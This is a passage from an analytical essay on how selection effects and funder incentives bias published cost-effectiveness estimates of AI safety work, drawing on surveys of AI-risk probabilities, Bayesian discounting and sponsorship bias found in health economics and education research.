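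The story of the five courses also depends on an audience that rewards disclosure. Coefficient Giving raises most of its money from people who can see its private reasoning, so it loses little if strangers think badly of its silence, which is Chen's argument about incentives. The story also assumes that the courses can't lie, but someone estimating the value of AI safety work can often reach a high number by choosing favourable inputs. A mediocre organisation can publish a high estimate as easily as an excellent organisation can, so publication alone doesn't distinguish them.

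Readers can learn more from silence when they had reason to expect a result. If a programme publishes a survey of its alumni every year and then misses a year, it is reasonable to ask why. The same is true if an organisation announces an evaluation before it has the results and never releases it. If a funder has a policy of publishing no estimates, the lack of an estimate for one grant is no evidence about that grant.

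### Discounting an interested estimate

A published estimate still needs a discount, especially when its publisher wants money. AI Safety Camp, for example, quoted its outside assessor's cost per new researcher in a funding appeal. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky proposed discounting an estimate by combining it with a prior, which is what the reader would have believed without seeing the estimate.

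Karnofsky's simplest illustration is a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews of 3.66 stars, the average. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores only about 4.0, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.9. Charity estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to work out a version for bell curves. The adjusted figure is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted in inverse proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the prior is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's standard deviation is also 1, the reader should believe 5. If its standard deviation is 10, the reader should believe about 0.1.

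Karnofsky assumed errors that were as likely to be too low as too high. He also wrote that the more GiveWell had dug into cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unwarranted optimism it had found, which suggests adding a term for bias. Working in logarithms, so that factors become sums:

adjusted = prior + w × (estimate − expected bias − prior)

w = V(prior) ÷ [V(prior) + V(error) + V(bias)]

V is variance, and V(bias) measures how unsure the reader is about the size of the bias. Suppose a reader expects training courses to add 5 researchers per $1 million, give or take a factor of three. A course reports 40, and the reader thinks ordinary error could also make that figure off by a factor of three.

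| What the reader believes about bias | Estimate after correction | Weight (w) | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 40 | 1/2 | 14 |
| It doubles the estimate exactly | 20 | 1/2 | 10 |
| It could be a factor of three either way | 40 | 1/3 | 10 |
| It doubles the estimate on average, give or take a factor of three | 20 | 1/3 | 7.9 |

In the last row, the corrected estimate is 20 ÷ 5 = 4 times the prior, and the adjusted figure is 5 × 4^(1/3), or about 7.9. A bias of known size does little harm, because the reader can halve the 40 and then trust the result as much as any other estimate with the same error, so its weight stays at a half. The reader can't remove an uncertain bias this way. It lowers the estimate's weight and pulls the answer towards the prior, even when the reader doesn't know which direction the bias runs in, as in the third row. An organisation that always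 exaggerates by a factor of two is therefore more useful to a donor than one that sometimes exaggerates by a factor of six and sometimes not at all.

More estimates from the same source help less than they seem to. Ten separate estimates of the same course by unbiased evaluators would cut the error variance to a tenth and raise the weight to 0.91. If all ten came from one organisation and shared the same uncertain bias, the weight would rise only to 0.48, and more estimates could never raise it above 0.5. Karnofsky similarly put more trust in conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis.

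A reader with a sound prior doesn't need to divide a published figure by 2.4 as well to allow for selection, because that would correct for the same thing twice. If an organisation publishes every estimate above the bar, the reader learns nothing from publication beyond the number itself, and using the prior already lowers an estimate that came out high by chance. Other published estimates are too high, however, so a prior based on them would be too high as well. The reader does need a further correction if the organisation ran several analyses of the same project and published only the highest. With errors of a factor of three, the highest of five honest estimates is typically about 3.6 times too high.

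Much depends on the prior, and people disagree about priors. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, considered an estimate of about $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. He assumed the figure described a charity in the top 5 per cent of those doing such work. The typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if nearly all the charities fell within a ten-thousandfold range of cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they fell within a tenfold range.

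Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates need adjusting but objected to using a bell curve everywhere, even on a logarithmic scale. Some health programmes save almost as much money as they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness extraordinarily high. If AI safety also has a few extreme successes, the formula will discount them too heavily, and a reader who applies it mechanically might dismiss an accurate estimate for one of the best projects in the field.

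Readers can also have a stake in the answer. Karnofsky preferred an openly stated intuition to a formula full of rough guesses, but he admitted that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Suppose an enthusiast starts with a prior of 20 researchers per $1 million and a sceptic starts with 5, and both use the assumptions in the last row of the table. The enthusiast sees a corrected estimate of 20 and stays at 20, while the sceptic moves from 5 to 7.9. Their views were four times apart and are still about two and a half times apart, even though both read the same estimate and discounted it in the same way.

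## Do the people who make these estimates already believe in the cause?

The people who write estimates have priors, just as readers do. In AI safety the most important one is usually the probability of catastrophe, which goes straight into the calculation:

value of a project = probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the project removes

Suppose a $1 million project removes one ten-thousandth of the risk of catastrophe, however large that risk is. An estimator who puts the risk at 25 per cent will calculate that the project averts 25 microdooms at $40,000 each, while one who puts it at 1 per cent will calculate that it averts one microdoom for $1 million. Their answers differ by a factor of 25 even though they agree about what the project does. That gap comes from a single input, whereas in the invented training course six inputs, each skewed by a factor of 1.5, together produced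 a gap of eleven.

If people who think the danger is large are more likely to make estimates, selection alone can skew the published figures this much, even if nobody steers their estimate toward the answer they want.

People who are more worried about catastrophe don't always give higher estimates, though. Some think catastrophe is nearly certain because they expect safety work to fail. Suppose the project cuts the odds of catastrophe, rather than the probability, by a small fixed fraction. Its value is then proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe, and is highest when p is 50 per cent. Someone who puts the probability at 25 per cent would still value the project about 19 times as highly as someone who puts it at 1 per cent, but someone at 95 per cent would value it the same as someone at 5 per cent.

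### Whose probabilities?

In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit surveyed leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median probability of 25 per cent (mean 34 per cent) that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The lowest answer was 5 per cent. The question covered every cause, so treating the 25 per cent as the risk from AI alone overstates what these people believe.

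The table lists this alongside other groups' answers and uses the simple formula to apply each median to the $1 million project. The comparison is rough because the questions differ.

| Group | What they estimated | Median | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 people at a Harvard talk on AI risk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | About 50% | $20,000 |
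| 59 leaders in the field, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | $40,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | $200,000 or $100,000 |
| 15 general existential-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% | $210,000 |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | $330,000 |
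| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | $2.6 million |

The summit's organisers warned that their respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. A guest list can leave out the most worried people as well as the least worried. Another critic listed schools of thought that a fair sample would include, among them academic machine learning but also campaigners for a pause in AI development and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose president co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

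Two 2021 surveys of AI risk researchers show how much the results depend on who is surveyed. One, by a MIRI employee, found a median estimate of 30 per cent for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what their operators want. The other found 10 per cent, although it also counted deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made its figure higher. Among respondents who named an employer, MIRI staff made up 5 of 27 in the first survey and 1 of 43 in the second. MIRI's respondents averaged 80 per cent and OpenAI's about 21 per cent. The second survey also offered fourteen answers below 10 per cent and only two above 90 per cent, which may have led respondents to think a low number was normal.

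The AI researchers come from a much broader population. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines turned the result into a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. However, the survey questions also counted severe disempowerment.

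Only 15 per cent of the invited researchers took part, and those worried about AI might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that this didn't drive the result. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Only about one respondent in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median was also 5 per cent among those who had given the subject little or no thought. AI Impacts is defending its own survey and has ties to the AI safety community, but enthusiasm for the cause doesn't easily explain that last figure.

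People who have barely thought about a question may not have a settled probability to report, and the wording of the question can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents does. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents gave a median of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. When asked for a one-in-so-many chance, they gave a figure 750,000 times lower.

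The gap between leaders and researchers also depends on the choice of average. A project's value rises in proportion to the probability, so a donor who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean. On the question that gave AI researchers a median of 5 per cent, their mean was 16.2 per cent, because some gave very high answers. The leaders' median is five times the researchers', but the leaders' mean is only about twice as high.

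### What forecasters expected

The lowest figures in the table come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. It included 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

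The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was higher in groups closer to the cause, rising from 0.38 per cent among superforecasters to 2 per cent among nuclear and biological risk experts, 3 per cent among AI experts and 4.75 per cent among general existential-risk experts. This could be because people who already believed in the risk were more likely to join those fields, or because people who know more about the risk rate it higher. The expert groups were small enough that the order among them could be due to chance, and only the superforecasters clearly differ from the rest.

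The tournament offers some support for the low figures. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to expect less risk, and the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24 per cent. But that fifth was five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, which may be easier in a small group that often discusses forecasts. One participant whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster later denied being one, and recalled that only about a third of the team took part.

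The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. A donor therefore can't cite better accuracy in this tournament as a reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to the AI experts' 3 per cent.

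The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An estimator who uses this panel must therefore choose a scenario, and the choice changes the result fivefold.

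In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance of the same outcome at 12 per cent. The panels contain different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. But the summit's guests aren't the only experts to give a figure close to 10 per cent. Superforecasters don't dismiss AI risk in general. In 2026 they put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70 per cent, while the experts put it at 62 per cent.

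### Sempere's argument

Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, argued in 2023 that very high estimates of AI risk partly reflect which arguments get made. The argument has five steps:

1. Some people spend their working lives finding and spreading reasons to think AI risk is high.
2. Hardly anyone has a job finding reasons to think it is low.
3. People who find the case weak usually go and do something else, so they never develop their objections.
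4. The available arguments therefore favour high risk, even if every author is honest.
5. A reader who weighs those arguments fairly will still arrive at too high a probability, and should lower it.

A member of Sempere's forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics. More people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders tend to have an answer ready for every common objection. They therefore appear to win the debate whether or not they are right. Sempere added that each newcomer considers the case alone and has one or two objections, while its defenders have years of practice at answering them.

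The Harvard talk in the table is a small example of such a meeting. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

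This fits Sempere's account of how newcomers change their minds, but it doesn't show that their final estimates were too high. A good argument would also move newcomers more than experts, who had presumably heard it before. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

Sempere put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at around 10 per cent, and directed his argument mainly at people who put it at 70 or 80 per cent or more. At 10 per cent, the $1 million project averts a microdoom for $100,000, which is two and a half times the cost at the leaders' median. So someone could accept his whole argument and still think AI safety is an excellent cause.

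### Do people worry because they know more?

One reply is that people become worried after studying the subject. A MIRI staff member who answered Sempere gave the institute's history as an example. According to this account, the founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and their change of mind lost the institute its first big donor, Peter Thiel, who stopped giving after concluding that it had become too gloomy.

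Survey evidence for the reply is mixed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. For example, 63 per cent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so this pattern would appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could claim expertise too.

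Two other results count against the reply. Before the Harvard talk, attendees who knew a lot about the arguments gave much the same estimates as those who knew little. Among AI researchers, excluding those who had given the subject even moderate thought did not change the median. If studying the subject usually made people alarmed, both comparisons should have shown some sign of it. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, which could hide the effect. People who knew little and weren't worried would mostly have stayed at home.

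Kestin and Soares raise the possibility that sceptics are also self-selected. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may avoid a career in building it, so AI researchers could be less worried than an equally informed group who never faced that career choice. Grace and colleagues found that 55 per cent of the AI researchers they asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70 per cent of those asked a separate question wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

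AI companies also have commercial reasons to play risk down, since alarm could bring regulation or drive away customers. The MIRI staff member thought the most important selection effect was machine-learning researchers' incentive to call the technology safe, because these researchers far outnumber safety researchers and people naturally defer to them. Such incentives are a good reason to be careful with a company's public statements, but they seem to explain less about AI Impacts' anonymous survey, in which researchers in industry, like those in universities, gave a median of at least 5 per cent.

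Incentives within the safety field don't all favour the highest estimate. The same staff member suggested that by 2023 the most comfortable position in effective altruism was a medium-sized probability, high enough to take the risk seriously but lower than MIRI's. A grant applicant might do better with an estimate of 15 per cent than with 1 or 90 per cent.

The last reply is that an argument's origin doesn't refute it. The staff member maintained that selection is usually just a reason to spend a little longer looking for the other side's case. That works when the other side has written its case down. But Sempere's third step is that the strongest sceptical case may not exist yet, because the people who could have made it lost interest, in which case searching longer won't find it.

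The first step still holds, since organisations do pay people to make the case for high risk. The second needs weakening, because thousands of AI researchers have the knowledge to object, some have a reason to, and the Forecasting Research Institute has paid sceptical forecasters to write down their reasoning. But few people seem to have spent years on the sceptical case, although nobody has measured how lopsided the arguments are. The third and fourth steps therefore remain plausible for detailed arguments, if not for opinions in general.

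The fifth step is the weakest. A reader who knows that the arguments are lopsided still doesn't know how far to lower the probability, because a true conclusion can also attract more advocates than critics. Better access to the other side's arguments may not bring the two sides' estimates closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither concerned nor sceptical forecasters moved much towards the other group. Sempere has given donors a good reason not to treat the field's probability as neutral, but they will need another source for a replacement.

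### Eight lives per dollar

In 2009, Anna Salamon presented a rough calculation that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), where she worked, saved about eight lives per dollar. If the calculation counted only the roughly 6.8 billion people then alive, it implied that a $1 million donation would save eight million lives in expectation by reducing the probability of extinction about 0.12 percentage points.

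How plausible that sounds depends on how high one thinks the risk is. If the risk is 25 per cent, $1 million would remove about a two-hundredth of it. At 1 per cent, the same donation would have to remove about an eighth, and at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, nearly a third. Someone who already believes the risk is high could therefore publish the figure without noticing anything odd, while a sceptic would see a small nonprofit claiming to solve much of the problem with enough money for a few salaries.

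Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, objected to estimates of this kind on two grounds. His 2011 post on expected value implies that readers should barely adjust their beliefs towards an enormous estimate built on guesses, because its error is enormous too. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he questioned whether the institute's work would reduce the risk at all, and declined to recommend it to donors. The second objection is more damaging because work that removes none of the risk has no value, however likely a catastrophe is. Even a donor who believes in the danger can therefore doubt the institute.

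Karnofsky announced in 2016 that he had changed his mind and now took AI risk much more seriously. He had started out sceptical and examined the subject for years, so he is a good example of someone who became concerned after studying it. But his case can't show how common such changes are, because people who look into AI risk and stay unconvinced seldom write about it.

### When the advocates favour a rival cause

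Estimates of AI safety's impact can also be biased downward if the people making them are committed to another cause. ALLFED, a charity that works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, promotes foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms. Its director, David Denkenberger, and three co-authors compared this work with AI safety in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes compared to artificial general intelligence safety* (2022) and found that the foods were probably the better use of money.

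They ran their model with two sets of inputs, one drawn partly from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes and the other from one of the authors. The foods ranked higher both times. Getting the same ranking with other people's numbers is some evidence against selection by belief, although the authors still designed the model themselves.

They also reported that reversing the result would require moving the three to five most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at the same time. That is less reassuring if the same optimistic view of the cause shaped all those inputs, as with the six favourable values for the invented training course.

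The 2022 tournament provides a partial outside check, because its participants had no particular stake in emergency food. Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 per cent, nearly twice the 2.13 per cent they gave AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, at 0.38 per cent against 0.074 per cent. The case for emergency food therefore depends heavily on how often a disaster that most people survive would still ruin humanity's long-term prospects, for instance by preventing civilisation from ever recovering.

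Hadshar also reports that, when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. When the superforecasters divided $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, their final answers put nuclear risk first and AI second.

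## How large are these biases in fields that have measured them?

Money and belief could both bias AI safety estimates, but there are too few estimates to measure how much. Health economics has thousands of estimates in a common unit, and education has enough for a smaller comparison. Researchers may choose parameters that give the results they want, and the closest thing to a test of this is a social science experiment that gave dozens of teams the same data.

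### Drug companies and the cost of a year of health

Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. To judge a new treatment, they divide its extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. A drug that costs $30,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY costs $60,000 per QALY. Insurers and governments compare that figure with a threshold, often $50,000 or $100,000, so a manufacturer can gain a lot from a lower cost per QALY.

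Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, compared 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021. Drug, device and biotechnology companies had paid for all or part of 2,437 of them. Among the 5,877 analyses that found a treatment both more effective and more expensive than its alternative, industry-sponsored ones reported a cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) 33 per cent lower than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 40), after adjusting for the disease, the region, the type of treatment and several features of the method. At that rate, a drug estimated to cost $60,000 per QALY in other analyses would be estimated to cost about $40,000 in a sponsored one, which implies about 1.5 times as much benefit per dollar.

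Xie and Zhou also compared the odds that an analysis would put a treatment below a given threshold. *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell, Urbach and colleagues, 2006) had made the same comparison with 494 studies published by the end of 2001.

| Threshold per QALY | Odds ratio, studies to 2001 | Odds ratio, studies to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.1 | not tested |
| $50,000 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
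| $100,000 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| $150,000 | not tested | 3.3 |

These odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of likelihood. In the newer data, 78 per cent of sponsored analyses came in below $50,000, compared with 65 per cent of the others. The odds of a result below that threshold were about twice as high for sponsored analyses, but the likelihood was only 1.2 times as high. The relative difference was larger for unfavourable results. Only 7 per cent of sponsored analyses put the treatment above $150,000 or found it both costlier and less effective, compared with 19 per cent of the others.

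Both teams used the same registry, so their samples overlap, but the older studies make up at most about 6 per cent of the newer sample. The pattern has therefore lasted two decades in mostly new analyses.

The main alternative explanation is that companies pay for analyses of better products. A company that expects a poor result may never commission the study, or may drop the product before then. Xie and Zhou also couldn't check whether each analysis had compared the treatment with a sensible alternative. Assigning sponsors at random would help settle the matter, much as researchers in Gujarat, India, randomly assigned pollution auditors.

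Better products probably don't explain the whole gap. Bell and colleagues cite research on submissions to NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. That research found that manufacturers submitted significantly lower costs per QALY than academic assessors calculated for the same treatments. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review of studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that every company-sponsored study favoured the sponsor's own statin, even against competing statins, though two drugs can't each be better value than the other for the same patients at the same prices.

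The most useful finding for AI safety is that Xie and Zhou saw a significant gap among model-based analyses but not among trial-based ones. Trial-based analyses use the costs and outcomes of patients in a clinical trial, while model-based analyses combine inputs from many sources and project the results years ahead. Motivated parameter choice would produce this pattern, because a modeller has more inputs to choose. But about nine in ten analyses in both groups used models, according to *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critique of the field's methods. The trial-based comparison is therefore much smaller and could have missed a real gap.

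A good quality score was little assurance against bias, since an analyst can document every input carefully and still choose favourable ones. The registry rates each analysis from 0 to 7 for its methods and reporting, and the gap between sponsored and other analyses was significant among those that scored above 3. Sponsored analyses were somewhat more likely than the others to score above 5.

The gap between industry-sponsored studies and others also persists whichever costs analysts count. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* reports a median of $18,000 per QALY for industry-sponsored studies and $31,000 for others when analysts counted only healthcare costs. When they counted costs to society as a whole, the medians were $27,000 and $36,000.

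The gap also doesn't measure how far sponsored analyses are from the truth. Xie and Zhou counted studies that didn't name a funder as non-industry, so any undisclosed company funding would make their gap too small. In Bell's data, a third of the studies named no funder, and their median was $18,900 per QALY. That is between the $13,083 of the industry studies and the $27,400 of the openly non-industry ones, as one would expect if companies had paid for some of them. Academics can also lean towards a favourable answer, and the comparison misses any bias the two groups share.

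### Developers who test their own teaching programmes

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compares studies that an education programme's developer conducted or funded with independent studies. Both kinds came from the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive run by the US Department of Education. Within the same programme, effects were 1.7 times as large in the developers' studies as in the independent ones.

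An effect size is the difference between pupils who had the programme and pupils who didn't, measured in standard deviations. Suppose an independent study finds an effect of 0.20, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. A developer's study of the same programme would typically find 0.34, enough to move that pupil to the 63rd. A school choosing between two programmes could easily pick the worse one if its developer was the only one who had tested it.

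The evidence is thinner than in health economics. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described a 2019 draft of the research that covered 96 independent and 73 developer studies of reading and mathematics. Only 18 programmes had both kinds of study. For those programmes, the developers' advantage in the draft was 80 per cent, slightly higher than the later figure.

Comparing studies of the same programme rules out the possibility that developers have better programmes, but developers may still deliver the programme better. They may train the teachers well, visit often and pick enthusiastic schools. The larger effect would then be real, but a school that bought the programme without that support shouldn't expect to match it.

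Other causes would make the evidence misleading even about the developer's own version. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. If three trials of a programme find effects of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, an independent team that publishes all three would report an average of 0.20. A developer who leaves out the weakest trial would report 0.275, which is 1.4 times as high, and one who publishes only the strongest would report 0.35, which is 1.75 times as high. Selective publication alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Wolf and colleagues found, though nobody knows how many trials developers have left unpublished.

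Developers can also choose whom to count and what to measure. According to The Hechinger Report, the reading specialist Timothy Shanahan recalled a study at the March 2019 research conference where Wolf presented the draft. The study left out struggling pupils who hadn't finished the programme but kept the weak readers in the comparison group. Developers also often write their own tests to suit what the programme teaches. Cheung and Slavin's review of 645 education studies, summarised in *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), found effects roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters made as on independent ones. An AI safety programme that sets its own success criteria has the same advantage.

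### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Even two studies of the same programme involve different pupils, so some of the gap could come from differences between the pupils rather than between the researchers. In 2018, Nate Breznau and two colleagues launched an experiment that avoided this problem by giving every research team the same survey data and the same question. They asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as healthcare and unemployment benefits. The teams first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as they thought best. Before they began, the researchers said whether their country should relax or toughen its immigration laws.

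The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The experiment's original report, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, concluded that the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs "barely predict" their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the data and disagreed. They used 1,253 models from 71 teams and classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration.

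Each estimate gives the change in public support when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. After adjusting for team size and the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were 8.5 percentage points higher than anti-immigration teams'. This difference is as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates. It is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 2 to 15 points.

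The two analyses differ mainly in how they treat the teams' choice of model. The original analysis tested whether attitudes mattered among teams that had made similar modelling choices. But if attitudes affect the result through those choices, holding the choices fixed hides the effect. Similarly, someone who gave two estimates of the invented training course identical inputs before comparing them would find that the estimators' hopes made no difference.

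Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey answers about different social programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net migration
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

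The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the most negative average results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive. No single choice mattered much, so a reviewer who checked the choices one at a time could have missed the pattern.

Borjas and Breznau attribute 68 per cent of the gap to the five choices, or 54 per cent with a different measure of attitudes. Both figures may be too high, because they scored each combination of choices by the average estimate of the teams that used it. When only one team used a combination, its score equals that team's estimate, even if the five choices had no effect on it.

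The teams' expectations seem to have mattered less than their preferences. In Borjas and Breznau's supplementary materials, a team's prior belief that immigration reduces support for social programmes did not significantly predict its average estimate, while its views on immigration policy did. But it isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would want. A commenter on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for welfare.

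Other researchers reviewed descriptions of the models without seeing the results or knowing which team built each model, and gave the moderate teams the highest marks. This could mean that the teams with strong views made worse choices, or only that reviewers prefer conventional choices.

The link between attitudes and results may not be robust. The unadjusted averages were close, at +1.4 points for the pro-immigration teams and −1.9 for the anti-immigration teams, and the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline. They defend this adjustment by arguing that a researcher's training can affect both political views and methods. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but objected to the adjustment. It compares teams with similar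 mixes of disciplines, so a team with a unique mix has no comparison. Four such teams, whose 80 estimates ran against the hypothesis, in effect dropped out. When Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the link was no longer significant.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and see no reason to change their conclusions. In their supplement, they had already tried two other ways of coding disciplines, which gave gaps of 6.8 and 8.0 points. They had also run 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant link in 88 per cent of them, using a lenient 10 per cent significance level. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant link in one in three. In a preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas add that the critics have checked more than ten studies and never found one to be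 robust, which they take as a sign that the checking may be biased.

Two pairs of researchers ran hundreds of analyses of the same data and came to opposite conclusions, each supporting what the pair had already published or the criticism it had set out to make. This is good evidence that defensible choices can change a result, as the original experiment had already shown, but it does not prove that political attitudes influence the results. Even Borjas and Breznau, in their City Journal article, called the average effect small and put more weight on the extreme results.

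Attitudes were also not randomly assigned, unlike the roles in the bargaining experiments. Those experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a stake can bias judgement, though the students in them were guessing a judge's award rather than building a model.

A vague question may cause much of the spread in honest analysts' results. Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed another experiment of this kind in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed* (2021) and found that results fell within a narrow range once they defined precisely what the teams were supposed to estimate.

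### Would the bias be larger in AI safety?

The gap in health economics, a factor of about 1.5, is no bigger than the bias in a single input in the invented training course, where six such biases produced a factor of eleven. Health economists also choose many inputs, but they share a standard unit, official guidelines recommend which costs and how many years to count, and many of their inputs come from trials with patients. An AI safety estimator may choose the unit as well as the inputs. In the Center for AI Safety's models, two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold.

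The lack of outcome data probably matters even more. A drug company's analyst can't easily claim that a drug doubles survival when a trial shows otherwise. No trial can measure how much a policy institute lowers the risk of catastrophe, so an optimistic guess can go uncorrected indefinitely. If the contrast between trial-based and model-based analyses is real, AI safety is in the worse position, because all its estimates of catastrophe averted depend on models.

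There are also reasons to expect less bias in AI safety estimates. Insurance coverage for a new drug can be worth far more than a typical AI safety grant, and no shareholders profit when a training course gets a good score. But a grant can decide whether a small organisation survives, and the students in the bargaining experiments favoured their own side with very little money at stake, so smaller sums may reduce the bias less than one would hope.

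AI safety estimators are often open about uncertainty, which helps more when they also publish their inputs. The Center for AI Safety's published code, for example, lets a sceptic try other values. But this openness doesn't remove bias. An estimator might report 100 researchers per $1 million, give or take a factor of three, when the best estimate is 40. The range includes 40, but the estimator still points donors to 100.

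The few corrections within the field can't show how large the bias typically is, since we know of them only because somebody checked. Ajeya Cotra's correction to the career changes claimed by 80,000 Hours was a factor of two, not far from the gaps in medicine and education. But it concerned what people would have done otherwise, not the value placed on their work. Where people argued over value, as with the quality weights for Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account, the creator's and the evaluator's figures differed by a factor of ten.

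A larger sample of AI safety estimates would help only partly. Researchers in medicine and education can compare estimators who have a stake in the result with people who don't much care whether a particular drug or reading programme succeeds. In AI safety, many of the outsiders who make estimates already think the cause is important, so comparing them with the organisations would miss any bias that both groups share.

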